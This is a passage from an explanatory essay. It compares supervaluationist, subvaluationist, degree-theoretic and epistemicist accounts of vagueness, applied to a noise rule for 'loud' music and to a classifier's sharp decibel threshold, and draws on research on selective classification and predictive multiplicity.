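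When a rule contains more than one vague word, the connections between the words limit which cut-offs can be combined. Suppose the noise rule also exempts "quiet" music from registration, and "quiet" has borderline cases between 50 and 75 decibels. One network flags music as loud from 65 decibels up, and another exempts music as quiet up to 70. Each cut-off is admissible for its own word, but music at 67 decibels gets both labels, and no precisification makes it both loud and quiet. An engineer who checked the two networks separately would miss this conflict.

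The theory also diagnoses the sorites as a valid argument whose premises are not all true. Each of the 200 conditionals is false on exactly one threshold. For example, "If music at 69.9 decibels is not loud, then music at 70.0 is not loud" is false only on the threshold 70.0. No conditional is superfalse, so nobody can point to the one that is false. But every threshold makes one of them false, so "all 200 conditionals are true" is superfalse.

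### The "definitely" operator

To describe borderline cases in the language itself, Fine adds an operator $D$, for "definitely". Leaving aside higher-order vagueness, $DA$ is true if $A$ is true on every admissible precisification, and it is borderline whether $A$ if neither $A$ nor its negation is definite:

$$I A \;=\; \neg D A \wedge \neg D \neg A$$

If $L(x)$ means "music at $x$ decibels is loud", then $D\,L(x)$ holds at 80 decibels and above, $D\,\neg L(x)$ holds at 60 and below, and $I\,L(x)$ holds in between.

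Some familiar forms of reasoning fail once the new operator is added. Whenever $A$ is supertrue, $DA$ is too, so $DA$ follows from $A$. Classical logic would then let us derive "not $A$" from "not $DA$". This fails for music at 70 decibels, because it is true that the music is not definitely loud, but it is not true that it is not loud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervaluationists must also reject conditional proof and reductio ad absurdum as general rules. So an auditor who shows that "this network matches the rule" is not true has not shown that it is false.

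### What this implies about the network's line

Here, "the network matches the rule" means that it flags all and only loud music. When "loud" is given a particular threshold, a network with a single line matches the rule if its line is at that threshold.

| Statement | Thresholds on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network with its line at 71.3 matches the rule | 1 of 200 | neither |
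| The network with its line at 85 matches the rule | 0 of 200 | superfalse |
| Some line is the correct one | 200 of 200 | supertrue |
| The network with its line at 65 errs somewhere | 199 of 200 | neither |
| Of the networks with lines at 65 and 71.3, at least one errs | 200 of 200 | supertrue |

If a word has at least two admissible precisifications, no network can match all of them, so "this network matches the rule" is not supertrue of any network. The statement is neither supertrue nor superfalse of a network whose verdicts match one of the precisifications. It is superfalse of every other network, including one that flags 65 decibels, passes 70 and flags 75.

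It is tempting to conclude that a network with only two verdicts can never comply exactly. That is correct if exact compliance means flagging the music that is definitely loud and passing the music that is definitely not, since music at 70 decibels belongs to neither group. If it means flagging all and only *loud* music, then whether a network with an admissible line complies is unsettled. (Whether an admissible line is good enough for practical purposes is a separate question.)

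Suppose inspectors use the network with its line at 65 and an appeals board uses the one at 71.3. The two networks give opposite verdicts on the 63 levels from 65.0 to 71.2. Wherever the threshold is, exactly one network is right about each of these levels, so together they make at least 63 mistakes. Yet none of their verdicts is definitely a mistake. Someone fined for music at 68 decibels can truly say that one of the two networks is wrong, but cannot truly say which.

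There may also be no settled answer to which of two networks makes fewer mistakes, even if one of them gets clear cases wrong. If the threshold is 80.0, a network with its line at 85 wrongly passes 50 levels (80.0 to 84.9), while the network at 71.3 wrongly flags 87 (71.3 to 79.9). So it is not supertrue that the network at 71.3 makes fewer mistakes. But the other network's 50 mistakes are mistakes on every admissible threshold, whereas the network at 71.3 makes no definite mistakes.

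Later decisions can shrink the set of admissible thresholds. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez use the term "standpoint" for a set of precisifications that fit a point of view or a context. If the town council announces that music at 70 decibels is loud, its standpoint contains only thresholds up to 70.0, and relative to it the network's threshold of 71.3 definitely fails to match the rule. Fine thinks languages often develop this way. Speakers settle new cases without changing what was already true, so the fines for music at 85 decibels stay correct.

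### Subvaluationism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that subvaluationists, unlike supervaluationists, count a statement as true if it is true on at least one precisification and false if it is false on at least one. On this view, many borderline statements are both true and false. For example, a shopper halfway through a revolving door is both inside and outside the building. The entry also cites experiments suggesting that people say "both" of borderline cases as readily as "neither".

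For subvaluationists, every "neither" in the table becomes "both true and false". An engineer who certifies that the network at 71.3 matches the rule says something true, and so does an inspector who denies it. The same is true of the network at 65. But "both networks match the rule" is false and not also true, because no threshold is at both 65 and 71.3. Subvaluationists must therefore deny that a conjunction of two truths is always true.

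They must also give up modus ponens, which fails at the last step of the sorites. Each of the 200 conditionals is true on at least one threshold, and the first 199 steps lead from truths to truths. In the last step, the premise "music at 79.9 decibels is not loud" is true on the threshold 80.0, and the conditional is true on all the others. But the conclusion, "music at 80.0 decibels is not loud", is false on every threshold.

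Fine suspects that the dispute may be merely verbal, since what a supervaluationist calls true is what a subvaluationist calls true and not false. He prefers the stricter notion because it is the one connected with assertion and verification. His preference seems right for compliance, because if a certificate is true of lines at 61 and 79 alike, and its denial is also true, a buyer learns from it only that the line is admissible.

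### Answering only when all candidates agree

A similar idea appears in machine learning research on classifiers that may decline to answer. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) consider a learner that starts with a set of candidate classifiers, keeps those that fit every labelled example, and answers only where all the ones it keeps agree. If one of the candidates is always right, the learner keeps it, so every answer the learner gives must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can answer more cases.

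Suppose the candidates are thresholds for "loud", the loudest recording labelled "not loud" is at 66.0 decibels, and the quietest labelled "loud" is at 74.0. The thresholds that fit the data run from 66.1 to 74.0, so the learner answers "not loud" up to 66.0, answers "loud" from 74.0 up, and abstains in between. It can decide whether to abstain without listing these thresholds, by adding the new recording to the data with each label in turn and checking whether any threshold still fits. At 70 decibels some threshold fits with either label, so the learner abstains. At 65 no threshold fits with the label "loud", so it answers "not loud".

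With finitely many candidates, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of unanswered cases shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but with infinitely many it may not shrink at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case for linear classifiers in which any learner that guarantees zero error has to abstain on everything.

If we replace the surviving thresholds with the admissible ones, the learner answers "loud" when music is definitely loud, "not loud" when it is definitely not loud, and otherwise abstains. These three responses match the three statuses in Fine's theory. The noise network has only two responses, so it cannot match all three.

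Real labels for "loud" would conflict, however. If two people label the same 70-decibel recording differently, no threshold fits both labels, so no candidate remains. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) studies a learner that handles such data by keeping every candidate whose error rate is close to the lowest. It again answers only where all of these agree. The guarantee is weaker. With high probability, its answers match those of the best candidate, which may be wrong.

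In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) add an opponent who can insert inputs of its choice, on which the learner may abstain without penalty. If the learner had to label every input, an opponent who could vary the sound level by arbitrarily small amounts could keep making it err by always choosing a level between the loudest known "not loud" and the quietest known "loud". In one variant, the opponent never commits to a threshold and only has to keep all the labels consistent with some threshold. A court that settles borderline noise cases one at a time is in a similar position, because it has no cut-off in mind but must not permit a louder sound after forbidding a quieter one.

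### Equally accurate models that disagree

Engineers usually deploy one model, although others might have done as well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls it "predictive multiplicity" when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one competing model contradicts the chosen model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the engineer switched to a single competitor. In a well-known dataset on reoffending, ambiguity was 44 per cent, and a competitor only 1 per cent less accurate than the best model gave different predictions for more than 17 per cent of people.

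Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the permitted loss of accuracy. This is because when two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more times than the total number of errors they make. The same reasoning gave the figure of 63 mistakes for the inspectors' and the appeals board's networks.

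Both measures count predictions on the training data, so they can miss disagreement among the admissible lines. If the engineer trained only on clear cases, all 200 admissible lines would fit perfectly, and ambiguity and discrepancy would both be zero. Suppose a new set has one recording at each of the 199 borderline levels. For every recording, at least one admissible line would contradict the network, whose line is at 71.3. The line at 60.1 would contradict the network most often, on 112 of the recordings.

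Recent studies find very different amounts of disagreement. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 classifiers of medical images in groups of 50. Models within a group differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two models from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which models in a group disagreed ranged from 1.2 per cent in one group of blood-cell classifiers to 50 per cent in one group of breast-ultrasound classifiers. Larger models disagreed less when they were also more accurate. The researchers recommend letting a group of models vote and sending cases without enough consensus to a human expert.

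Singh and Castillo (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, with data on 17,542 releases, and found that many similarly accurate models can agree far more than the theoretical worst case suggests. They required every model to raise the risk score for adverse facts and lower it for progress in rehabilitation, much as a penumbral connection requires any sound louder than a loud one to be loud. Where the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns. The equivalent for the noise rule would be to flag music only if it would be flagged under every admissible line, which puts the line at 80.0.

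### Data limit hypotheses, meaning limits precisifications

These methods resemble supervaluationism in form, but their candidates are hypotheses about something that has a correct answer. We can check which models were right about a prisoner by seeing whether he returns to prison within five years of release, but no later outcome would settle whether music at 70 decibels is loud.

More data also reduce the number of hypotheses without reducing the number of precisifications. As people label more recordings, the thresholds with nearly the lowest error rate converge on 71.3 decibels, where the labellers split evenly, so Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's learner eventually classifies music at 70 decibels as "not loud". Music at 70 is still borderline, and the extra labels only show which answer most labellers give. With very few labels, a learner can instead abstain on a clear case. If the only labelled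 recordings are at 50 and 90 decibels, El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner abstains at 85, which is clearly loud.

Supervaluationism also treats agreement among all precisifications as making a sentence true, whereas agreement among models is only evidence that their answer is correct. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 models in a group classified the same wrong way. Methods for removing disagreement also rely on correct labels. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose correcting labels that no good model can predict, fixing models that are biased around a given case by using held-out data, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree around that case. Supervaluationists would say that borderline loud music has no correct label for a model to be biased away from. These methods could still make the networks agree,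 but that would not make 70 decibels definitely loud or definitely not loud.

### Truths without true instances

Supervaluationists say that some level is the first loud one, but that it is not true of any particular level that it is the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a worry about "ontological honesty", because supervaluationists seem to assert that there is a cut-off and then take it back.

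Fine answers with an example of an ambiguous sentence, "John went to the bank or he did not." If John has gone only to the river bank, the first half is true when "bank" means a river bank and the second half is true when it means a financial one, so the whole sentence is true on both meanings. Similarly, every threshold makes some level the first loud one, but which level that is depends on the threshold. Fine thinks vagueness differs from ambiguity in how speakers grasp the options. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several superimposed pictures, and a vague one to a single unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

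The "definitely" operator makes the reply more exact. Let $C(t)$ mean that the cut-off is at $t$. Supervaluationists accept the first of these formulas and reject the second:

$$D\,\exists t\,C(t) \qquad\qquad \exists t\,D\,C(t)$$

People who hear "there is a cut-off" probably take it to mean that some particular level is definitely the cut-off, which supervaluationists deny. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, reports that Keefe defends the theory with this "definitely" operator, but objects that the resulting logic is no longer classical. The reply explains why the sentence sounds false without making it sound true, and supervaluationists still have to assert it, even though their theory's main attraction is that it avoids hidden cut-offs.

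Another drawback concerns truth. Williamson's argument for epistemicism uses the principle that a statement that P is true if and only if P. Supervaluationists accept that music at 70 decibels is either loud or not loud. With that principle, it would follow that either "it is loud" or "it is not loud" is true, so there would be no truth-value gap. Fine replies that the argument conflates two notions of truth. Of the two, only truth on a single precisification obeys the principle, and only supertruth allows gaps. This blocks the argument, but supervaluationists then have no single notion of truth that does both.

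Fine later abandoned the theory. *The Possibility of Vagueness* proposes that vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than any single one. On the Stanford entry's account of this later view, one cannot deny that music at a given volume is either loud or not loud, but one can deny the conjunction of all such statements along a series of volumes, because the conjunction implies a sharp cut-off. Williamson has objected that the new logic rules out an even larger number of innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic, which is itself weaker than classical logic.

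### Whether a more precise word still means the same

In *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, Fodor and Lepore do not dispute the mathematics of supervaluations, but they argue that making a vague word precise changes its meaning. Suppose that Al, who has hair on a ninth of his head, is borderline bald. No discovery could show that people with that much hair are definitely bald, so it is a conceptual truth that they are borderline. Supervaluationists want precisifications to respect conceptual truths, which is why they exclude any that makes something both red and pink. Fodor and Lepore argue that they must therefore also exclude any that makes Al bald or not bald.

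Fine's paper already contains part of a reply. He holds that the ways speakers could make a word more precise are part of its meaning, and that making a word more precise differs from an ordinary change of meaning because it keeps every settled truth. Fodor and Lepore answer that keeping the settled truths is the wrong test. A calendar reform that skipped one day, so that the third of next month fell on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, would change which days are Tuesdays but not what "Tuesday" means. A reform that introduced a six-day week in which Wednesday followed Monday would change what the words mean, because it is a conceptual truth that a week has seven days.

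Fine's operator supports a better reply. On his definition, "it is borderline whether Al is bald" concerns all the precisifications together, so it is true on each of them, including those on which Al is bald. Likewise, on the threshold 65.0, music at 70 decibels is both loud and a borderline case of "loud", so the conceptual truth is preserved. Fodor and Lepore could respond, as they do to a related proposal, that truth on a precisification is then not ordinary truth, and that it is unclear why truth on every precisification should make a sentence true. This is a fair question about how supervaluationists define truth, but it doesn't show that their thresholds distort the meaning of "loud".

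Fodor and Lepore distinguish precisifying from stipulating. A census may count married men who live apart from their wives as bachelors, and a school lunch programme may count ketchup as a vegetable, though nobody thinks the words mean this. If they are right, an engineer who adopts the line at 71.3 decibels is stipulating that music at or above that level counts as loud when the town issues fines. Acceptable stipulations often contradict clear cases, so a line at 85 could also be acceptable. To reject it, the town would have to appeal to the limits of the engineer's authority rather than to the nature of precisification. It would argue that the rule forbids loud music, that music at 82 decibels is loud, and that nobody authorised her to permit it.

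## The degree-theoretic view that a rule applies more or less

Degree theorists hold that "loud" applies to some sounds more than to others, so "this music is loud" can be partly true. Its degree of truth runs from 0, for music that is clearly not loud, to 1, for music that clearly is. Almost anyone would say that music at 79 decibels is much closer to being loud than music at 61, and degrees can capture this difference. Supervaluationists give both the same status, since they hold that it is neither true nor false that either is loud. On the degree view, the network's line can be a better or worse approximation, because it reduces these degrees to a yes or a no.

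For the noise rule, suppose that loudness rises evenly across the borderline range:

$$d(x)=\frac{x-60}{20}\qquad\text{for } 60\le x\le 80$$

Music at 70 decibels is then loud to degree 0.5, and music at 71.3 to degree 0.565.

### Fuzzy logic

The best-known degree theory comes from the electrical engineer Zadeh. *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) defines a fuzzy set by a function that gives every object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested grades of 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, and he called such a function precise but subjective. The grade of "not A" is 1 minus the grade of A. The grade of "A and B" is the lower of the grades of A and B, and the grade of "A or B" is the higher. Logicians call rules like these truth-functional, because the grade of a compound depends only on the grades of its parts.

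The sorites also needs a rule for "if". Marra (2013), in *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, sets out the one from Łukasiewicz logic, a system that dates from the 1920s. Writing $w(A)$ for the degree to which A is true:

$$w(A\rightarrow B)=\min\{1,\;1-(w(A)-w(B))\}$$

A conditional "if A, then B" is fully true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between them. "Music at 60.0 decibels is not loud" is true to degree 1 and "music at 60.1 decibels is not loud" to degree 0.995, so the conditional that links them is true to degree 0.995, as are the other 199 conditionals. Each of the 200 steps loses 0.005, so the conclusion is true to degree 0. Machina (1976), in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness*, concludes that the key premise is "almost, but not quite, fully true", which would explain why people accept it.

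Whether the sorites argument is valid depends on the definition of validity. If a valid argument only has to lead from fully true premises to a fully true conclusion, the sorites is valid and the fault lies in its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machina has a stricter requirement, that the conclusion be at least as true as the least true premise. Modus ponens does not meet this requirement. "Music at 70.0 decibels is not loud" is true to degree 0.5 and the next conditional to degree 0.995, but the conclusion, "music at 70.1 decibels is not loud", is true only to degree 0.495.

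Joseph Goguen, another pioneer of fuzzy logic, based his system on multiplication, so his rule for "if" uses division instead of subtraction. When B is less true than A, the conditional "if A, then B" has degree $w(B)/w(A)$. This makes almost no difference early in the series. But between 79.8 and 79.9 decibels the degree of "not loud" halves, from 0.01 to 0.005, so that conditional is only half true, and the last one is wholly false. Whether every step is nearly true therefore depends on the rule for "if" as well as on the degrees.

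### Vagueness as closeness

Nicholas Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) makes degrees part of the definition of vagueness. Fermüller (2010) explains in a review of the same title that Smith replaces tolerance with a weaker principle called closeness. If two sounds are very similar in volume, closeness requires only that "this is loud" be very nearly as true of one as of the other. It permits a small loss of truth at each step, so it does not lead to paradox. In most situations people can ignore the loss and act as if tolerance held, and Smith thinks this is why the sorites persuades them.

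Smith also separates two complaints about sharp lines. The location complaint is that nothing seems to put the line at 71.3 decibels rather than 71.2. The jolt complaint is that a tenth of a decibel changes the verdict from one extreme to the other. Adding a third truth value for borderline cases replaces the jolt with two smaller ones, whereas a continuum of degrees removes it. The noise network's verdicts violate closeness at 71.3 decibels, but its scores do not, because they rise smoothly.

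Unlike most fuzzy logicians, Smith keeps classical logic. He does this with an unusual definition of consequence, which Williams (2011) sets out in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, another review of the book. A conclusion follows if it is true to degree 0.5 or more whenever the premises are true to a degree above 0.5. If "if A then B" means "not A or B", its degree of truth is the higher of the degrees of "not A" and "B". In the noise example, 198 of the 200 conditionals are then true to a degree above 0.5. The exceptions are the steps from 69.9 to 70.0 and from 70.0 to 70.1, which are true to degree 0.5 exactly. So the sorites is valid, but two of its premises are not true enough to reason from. Since these two are only half true, Smith cannot explain their appeal by saying they are nearly true, and has to explain it by closeness instead. Fermüller adds that Smith's consequence relation no longer matches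 classical logic if the language also contains Łukasiewicz's "if".

### Edgington's verities

Dorothy Edgington's degrees behave like probabilities. She calls them verities, meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth, and Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains how they combine. "Not A" again gets 1 minus the value of A, but "A and B" depends on how the two are related:

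$$v(A\wedge B)=v(A)\cdot v(B\mid A)$$

The conditional verity of B given A, $v(B\mid A)$, is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we decide that music at 70 decibels is loud, we must count music at 71 as loud too, so that conditional verity is 1. If we decide instead that music at 71 is loud, the borderline range shrinks to the levels from 60 to 71, and the verity of "music at 70 is loud" rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. "This music is loud and not loud" always gets 0, because "not loud" gets 0 once we count the music as loud.

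Edgington's treatment of the sorites relies on a theorem that Ernest Adams proved for probabilities. In a valid argument, the conclusion's probability cannot fall short of 1 by more than the premises' shortfalls added together. Ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each can therefore lead to a conclusion with probability 0. The same holds for verities. Each step of the sorites can be written in the form "it is not the case that music at 70.0 decibels is not loud while music at 70.1 is". Each of the 200 steps falls short by 0.005, so the total is exactly 1, just enough for the conclusion to be clearly false.

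She compares this with the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Small doubts about each sentence add up to a large doubt that all of them are true.

Keefe thinks the comparison with the preface paradox fails for a shorter version of the sorites, which replaces the 200 steps with one generalisation: a tenth of a decibel never makes the difference. The preface writer does not believe that all her sentences are true, but people find this generalisation compelling even though its verity is 0. Edgington answers that the long version is more basic and we have to understand the generalisation through its instances. Keefe objects that hardly anyone has considered the instances one by one. She says that we accept each because we already think such a small difference cannot matter, and that this reason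 supports the generalisation directly. Fuzzy logic handles the generalisation better, because with Łukasiewicz's "if" a generalisation is as true as its least true instance, which makes this one true to degree 0.995.

Edgington denies that verities are new truth values and suggests that her account and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* argues that they do compete, because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities and truth values are related. A more basic question is why closeness to clear truth should obey the laws of probability. Decock and Douven (2017) try to derive this from how our concepts relate to each other, building on work by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee.

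*Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) describes Kamp and Partee's idea of counting precisifications. The degree to which a man is tall is the proportion of admissible cut-offs he reaches. If these run from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 is tall to degree 0.2. The precisifications must respect the order of heights, since otherwise every borderline man would be tall on exactly half of them. Music at 71.3 decibels is loud on 113 of the 200 admissible thresholds, which again gives 0.565. Because these degrees are proportions, they obey the laws of probability.

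### How far each line is off

A degree theorist can measure how badly a sharp line represents loudness. Flagging a recording treats it as loud to degree 1, and passing it treats it as loud to degree 0. Just below 71.3 decibels the network passes music that is loud to a degree of almost 0.565, so its verdict is off by that much. At 71.3 it flags the music and is off by 0.435. For a line at $c$, adding up these errors over the whole range gives

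$$\int_{60}^{c}\frac{x-60}{20}\,dx+\int_{c}^{80}\frac{80-x}{20}\,dx \;=\; 5+\frac{(c-70)^2}{20}$$

The unit is degrees of loudness times decibels, or decibel-units for short. Being completely wrong across a band one decibel wide counts as 1.

| Line (decibels) | Largest error at one level | Total error (decibel-units) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 71.3 | 0.565 | 5.08 |
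| 80 | almost 1 | 10.0 |

A line at 60 decibels is strictly inadmissible because it flags music at exactly 60, but an admissible line just above it has practically the same total. So lines inside the admissible range are not equally good. The network's line is within 0.09 of the best possible, while lines near the ends of the range are about twice as bad. Even the best line misstates loudness by 5 decibel-units, and retraining cannot reduce that while the network has only two verdicts.

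### The same number as an expected error

An epistemicist can arrive at the same figures. Suppose she thinks the unknown cut-off, $T$, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 80 decibels. For any $x$ in that range, the probability that $T$ is at or below $x$ is then $(x-60)/20$, which equals the degree theorist's $d(x)$.

A network with its line at $c$ is wrong about every level between $c$ and $T$, a band of width $|c-T|$. Consider a single level $x$. If the network passes music at that level, it is wrong if the cut-off lies at or below $x$, and the chance of that is $d(x)$. If it flags the music, its chance of being wrong is $1-d(x)$. These are the errors the degree theorist assigned to the same verdicts. Let $v_c(x)$ be 1 where the network flags and 0 where it passes. Adding up over all levels then gives

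$$\mathbb{E}\,|c-T|=\int \bigl|v_c(x)-P(T\le x)\bigr|\,dx=\int \bigl|v_c(x)-d(x)\bigr|\,dx$$

So 5.08 is also the average distance between the network's line and the unknown cut-off. This identity holds whenever the degree at each level equals the chance that the cut-off lies at or below that level, even if loudness rises unevenly. In every such case, the best line is where the degree and the chance both reach one half.

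The two theories therefore rank sharp lines alike, but they give the number different meanings. For the epistemicist, 5.08 is only a reasonable expectation of the network's error. If the cut-off is at 68.2 decibels, she thinks the real error is 3.1, and if she knew the cut-off, she could move the line there and reduce the error to 0. For the degree theorist, 5.08 is the real error, and there is no unknown cut-off. A supervaluationist can calculate the same average over her 200 thresholds, but she needs a reason to weight them equally, and the fact that they are all "admissible" doesn't give her one.

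### What a network's score measures

In the example, the network's score differs from the degree of loudness. The score is 0.5 at 71.3 decibels, where the degree is 0.565, and only about 0.04 at 65 decibels, where the degree is 0.25. If the score were the true degree, the best possible line would be at 71.3 decibels, with a total error of about 2.8 decibel-units, and a line at 70 would be slightly worse, at about 3.0. An engineer who uses the scores to justify the line is therefore assuming that they are degrees of loudness.

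A score of 0.5 could represent a degree of truth, the probability that the label "loud" is correct, or the share of annotators who would choose that label. Zadeh insisted that grades of membership are "completely nonstatistical in nature". To see how they differ from probabilities, suppose a faulty microphone produces a recording that is equally likely to come from music at 55 decibels or at 85. The probability that the music was loud is 0.5, but its degree of loudness is either 0 or 1. If an undamaged recording comes from music at exactly 70 decibels, its degree of loudness is 0.5 and no uncertainty remains about the volume. On Smith's account, as Williams describes it, confidence should equal the expected degree of truth, so a listener should be 0.5 confident that the music was loud in both cases. She can't tell from the score alone which case she is in, although a better microphone would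 help only in the first.

Agreement among annotators is also distinct from degree of membership. Hampton imagines that 60 per cent of people call chess a sport, and warns against reading this figure directly as membership to degree 0.6. Each person might be unsure and say yes 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent might firmly believe that chess is a sport and the rest firmly deny it. Forced choices can also exaggerate a degree. If everyone thinks music at 75 decibels is three-quarters loud but has to answer yes or no, they may all answer yes.

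Engineers often check whether a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the frequencies of the labels. Among recordings that score 0.7, for example, 70 per cent should carry the label "loud". Calibration is useful, but it does not show which of the three readings is correct. If 50 of 100 recordings that score 0.5 carry the label, the cause could be borderline music that divided the annotators, damaged recordings of music that was clearly loud or clearly not, or a hidden cut-off that half the annotators got wrong. The network is equally well calibrated in each case. A network that gave every recording a score of 0.5 would also be calibrated, provided half of all the recordings carried the label.

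Asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no labels doesn't settle whether a term applies by degree either. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of how well phrases such as "recently" and "a long time ago" fitted events like a birthday or a sabbatical. The researchers rescaled 16,800 ratings to between 0 and 1 and, citing Williamson, treated them as probabilities about sharp but unknown boundaries. A fuzzy logician could fit the same curves to the same ratings and call the results degrees of membership.

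### Graded and random verdicts

If loudness comes in degrees, the obvious improvement is to make the response come in degrees too. Suppose the full fine is $100 and the town charges in proportion to loudness, so that a bar playing music at 71.3 decibels pays $56.50. For the degree theorist, this policy has no error. Adding just one intermediate response to a sharp rule also reduces the error. Zadeh suggested two levels of membership, with objects above the higher level belonging to the set, objects below the lower level not belonging, and those in between having an indeterminate status. With levels of 0.75 and 0.25, the town would fine bars at 75 decibels or more, do nothing at 65 or less, and issue warnings in between. If a warning counts as 0.5, the total error is 2.5 decibel-units, half that of the best sharp line.

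Here the epistemicist and the degree theorist no longer agree. She thinks the bar should have paid either $100 or nothing, so a fine of $56.50 is certainly wrong. If she counts errors as before, the proportional policy has an expected error of

$$\int_{60}^{80}2\,d(x)\bigl(1-d(x)\bigr)\,dx\approx 6.67$$

which is worse than a sharp line at 70. (If she squares the errors, so that one large mistake counts for more than several small ones, the proportional policy wins by 3.33 to 5.0.) The choice between the two theories thus matters little for where to put a sharp line, but it can matter for whether to have one.

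Random verdicts are a poor substitute for graded ones. If the network randomly flagged 56.5 per cent of recordings at 71.3 decibels, one bar could pay $100 and another nothing for playing the same song at the same volume. Williams draws a similar contrast between being half confident of a half-true sentence and being disposed to assert it half the time, and thinks these attitudes amount to different theories of vagueness. Randomising also does worse than always flagging on the degree theorist's measure at 71.3 decibels, with an average error of 0.49 compared with 0.435. Over the whole range, the random policy's error is 6.67 on both the epistemicist's and the degree theorist's measures.

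A lottery has some appeal when the response cannot come in degrees, as when the town must either revoke a bar's licence or not. Bars at 71.2 and 71.3 decibels would have nearly the same chance of keeping their licences, whereas with a sharp line between them only one would keep its licence. But an owner who loses her licence can still complain that an identical bar kept its own. A response that does come in degrees, such as an earlier closing time, would usually be better.

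The response also need not be proportional to the degree to which a rule applies. Someone who wants coffee may not want a drink halfway between coffee and tea at all. Similarly, a town might think that only clearly loud music deserves a fine, and charge nothing until the music is loud to a degree close to 1.

### Artificial precision

The most common objection to degree theories is that they replace an implausibly exact line with implausibly exact numbers. Keefe, whom Marra quotes, asks what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. The same objection applies to the assumption that loudness rises evenly with decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each increase of 10 decibels multiplies the intensity of the sound by ten. If loudness rose evenly with intensity instead, music at 71.3 decibels would be loud only to degree 0.13, and the best sharp line would be at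 about 77 decibels. Even on the decibel scale, the curve could flatten towards the ends, as Hampton proposes, which would raise the degree at 71.3 decibels to 0.62. The way people ordinarily use "loud" doesn't seem to settle which curve is correct.

Mark Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him and offers degree theorists a reply. A triangle is a bad model of a circle, but polygons become better models as they gain sides, even though they still use only straight lines. The comparison is limited because we know what a circle is and can check how closely a polygon fits it, whereas we have no independent access to the true curve for "loud".

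The logician Petr Hájek, whom Marra also quotes, replies that fuzzy logic is the study of which inferences are sound and was never a technique for assigning degrees to particular sentences. This defends the logic, but the engineer still needs actual degrees to calculate that her line is off by 5.08.

Smith's reply is more useful to her. He accepts that no single assignment of degrees is correct, and holds that many are acceptable. We can assert whatever is true on all of them. If the curves based on decibels and on intensity are both acceptable, we can still say that a line at 70 decibels is better than one at 60, because both curves agree. We cannot say that it is better than one at 71.3, because on the intensity curve it is worse. The broad ranking therefore holds, but finer comparisons may not. This approach borrows the supervaluationist's main device, but Smith argues that he still needs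 degrees because having many assignments deals with the problem of location, while only degrees remove the jolt.

Real music raises a further difficulty, because volume is not the only thing that counts. The Stanford entry on the sorites points out that when two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. A network's scores still rank every pair of recordings, including a quiet track with a pounding bass and a louder one without it.

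### Loud and not loud

Truth-functional theories also have trouble with compound sentences. At 70 decibels, "this music is loud" and "this music is not loud" are both true to degree 0.5, so by Zadeh's rule "this music is loud and not loud" is also true to degree 0.5. Many philosophers think it should be plainly false. Hedging causes a similar problem. People who hesitate to call a man tall may readily say that he is "either tall or of average height". If "or" takes the higher of the two degrees, the hedged sentence is only as true as the truer of its two parts, so its degree of truth cannot explain why it is so much easier to assert.

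Machina accepts that seeming contradictions can be half true. Experiments in which people say "both" of borderline cases give this some support. Hampton suggests that when people reject "loud and not loud", they may be responding to the wording, which looks like a contradiction, without consulting any degrees. Smith (2017) maintains in *Undead argument* that the objection keeps returning despite several adequate rebuttals.

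These replies work less well for sentences that relate two different sounds. "Music at 70 decibels is loud and music at 71 is not" isn't formally a contradiction, and nobody seems inclined to assert it. Zadeh's rule makes it true to degree 0.45, whereas Edgington's makes it true to degree 0, as the penumbral connection between its halves requires (if music at 70 decibels is loud, so is music at 71).

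Williams raises a different objection to Smith, whose logic counts "loud or not loud" as a logical truth. On Smith's own account of belief, someone who knows that the music is exactly half loud should be only half confident of that sentence. Smith can consistently accept this, but then his logic no longer guides what to believe. Williams prefers degrees based on precisifications, on which contradictions are never half true.

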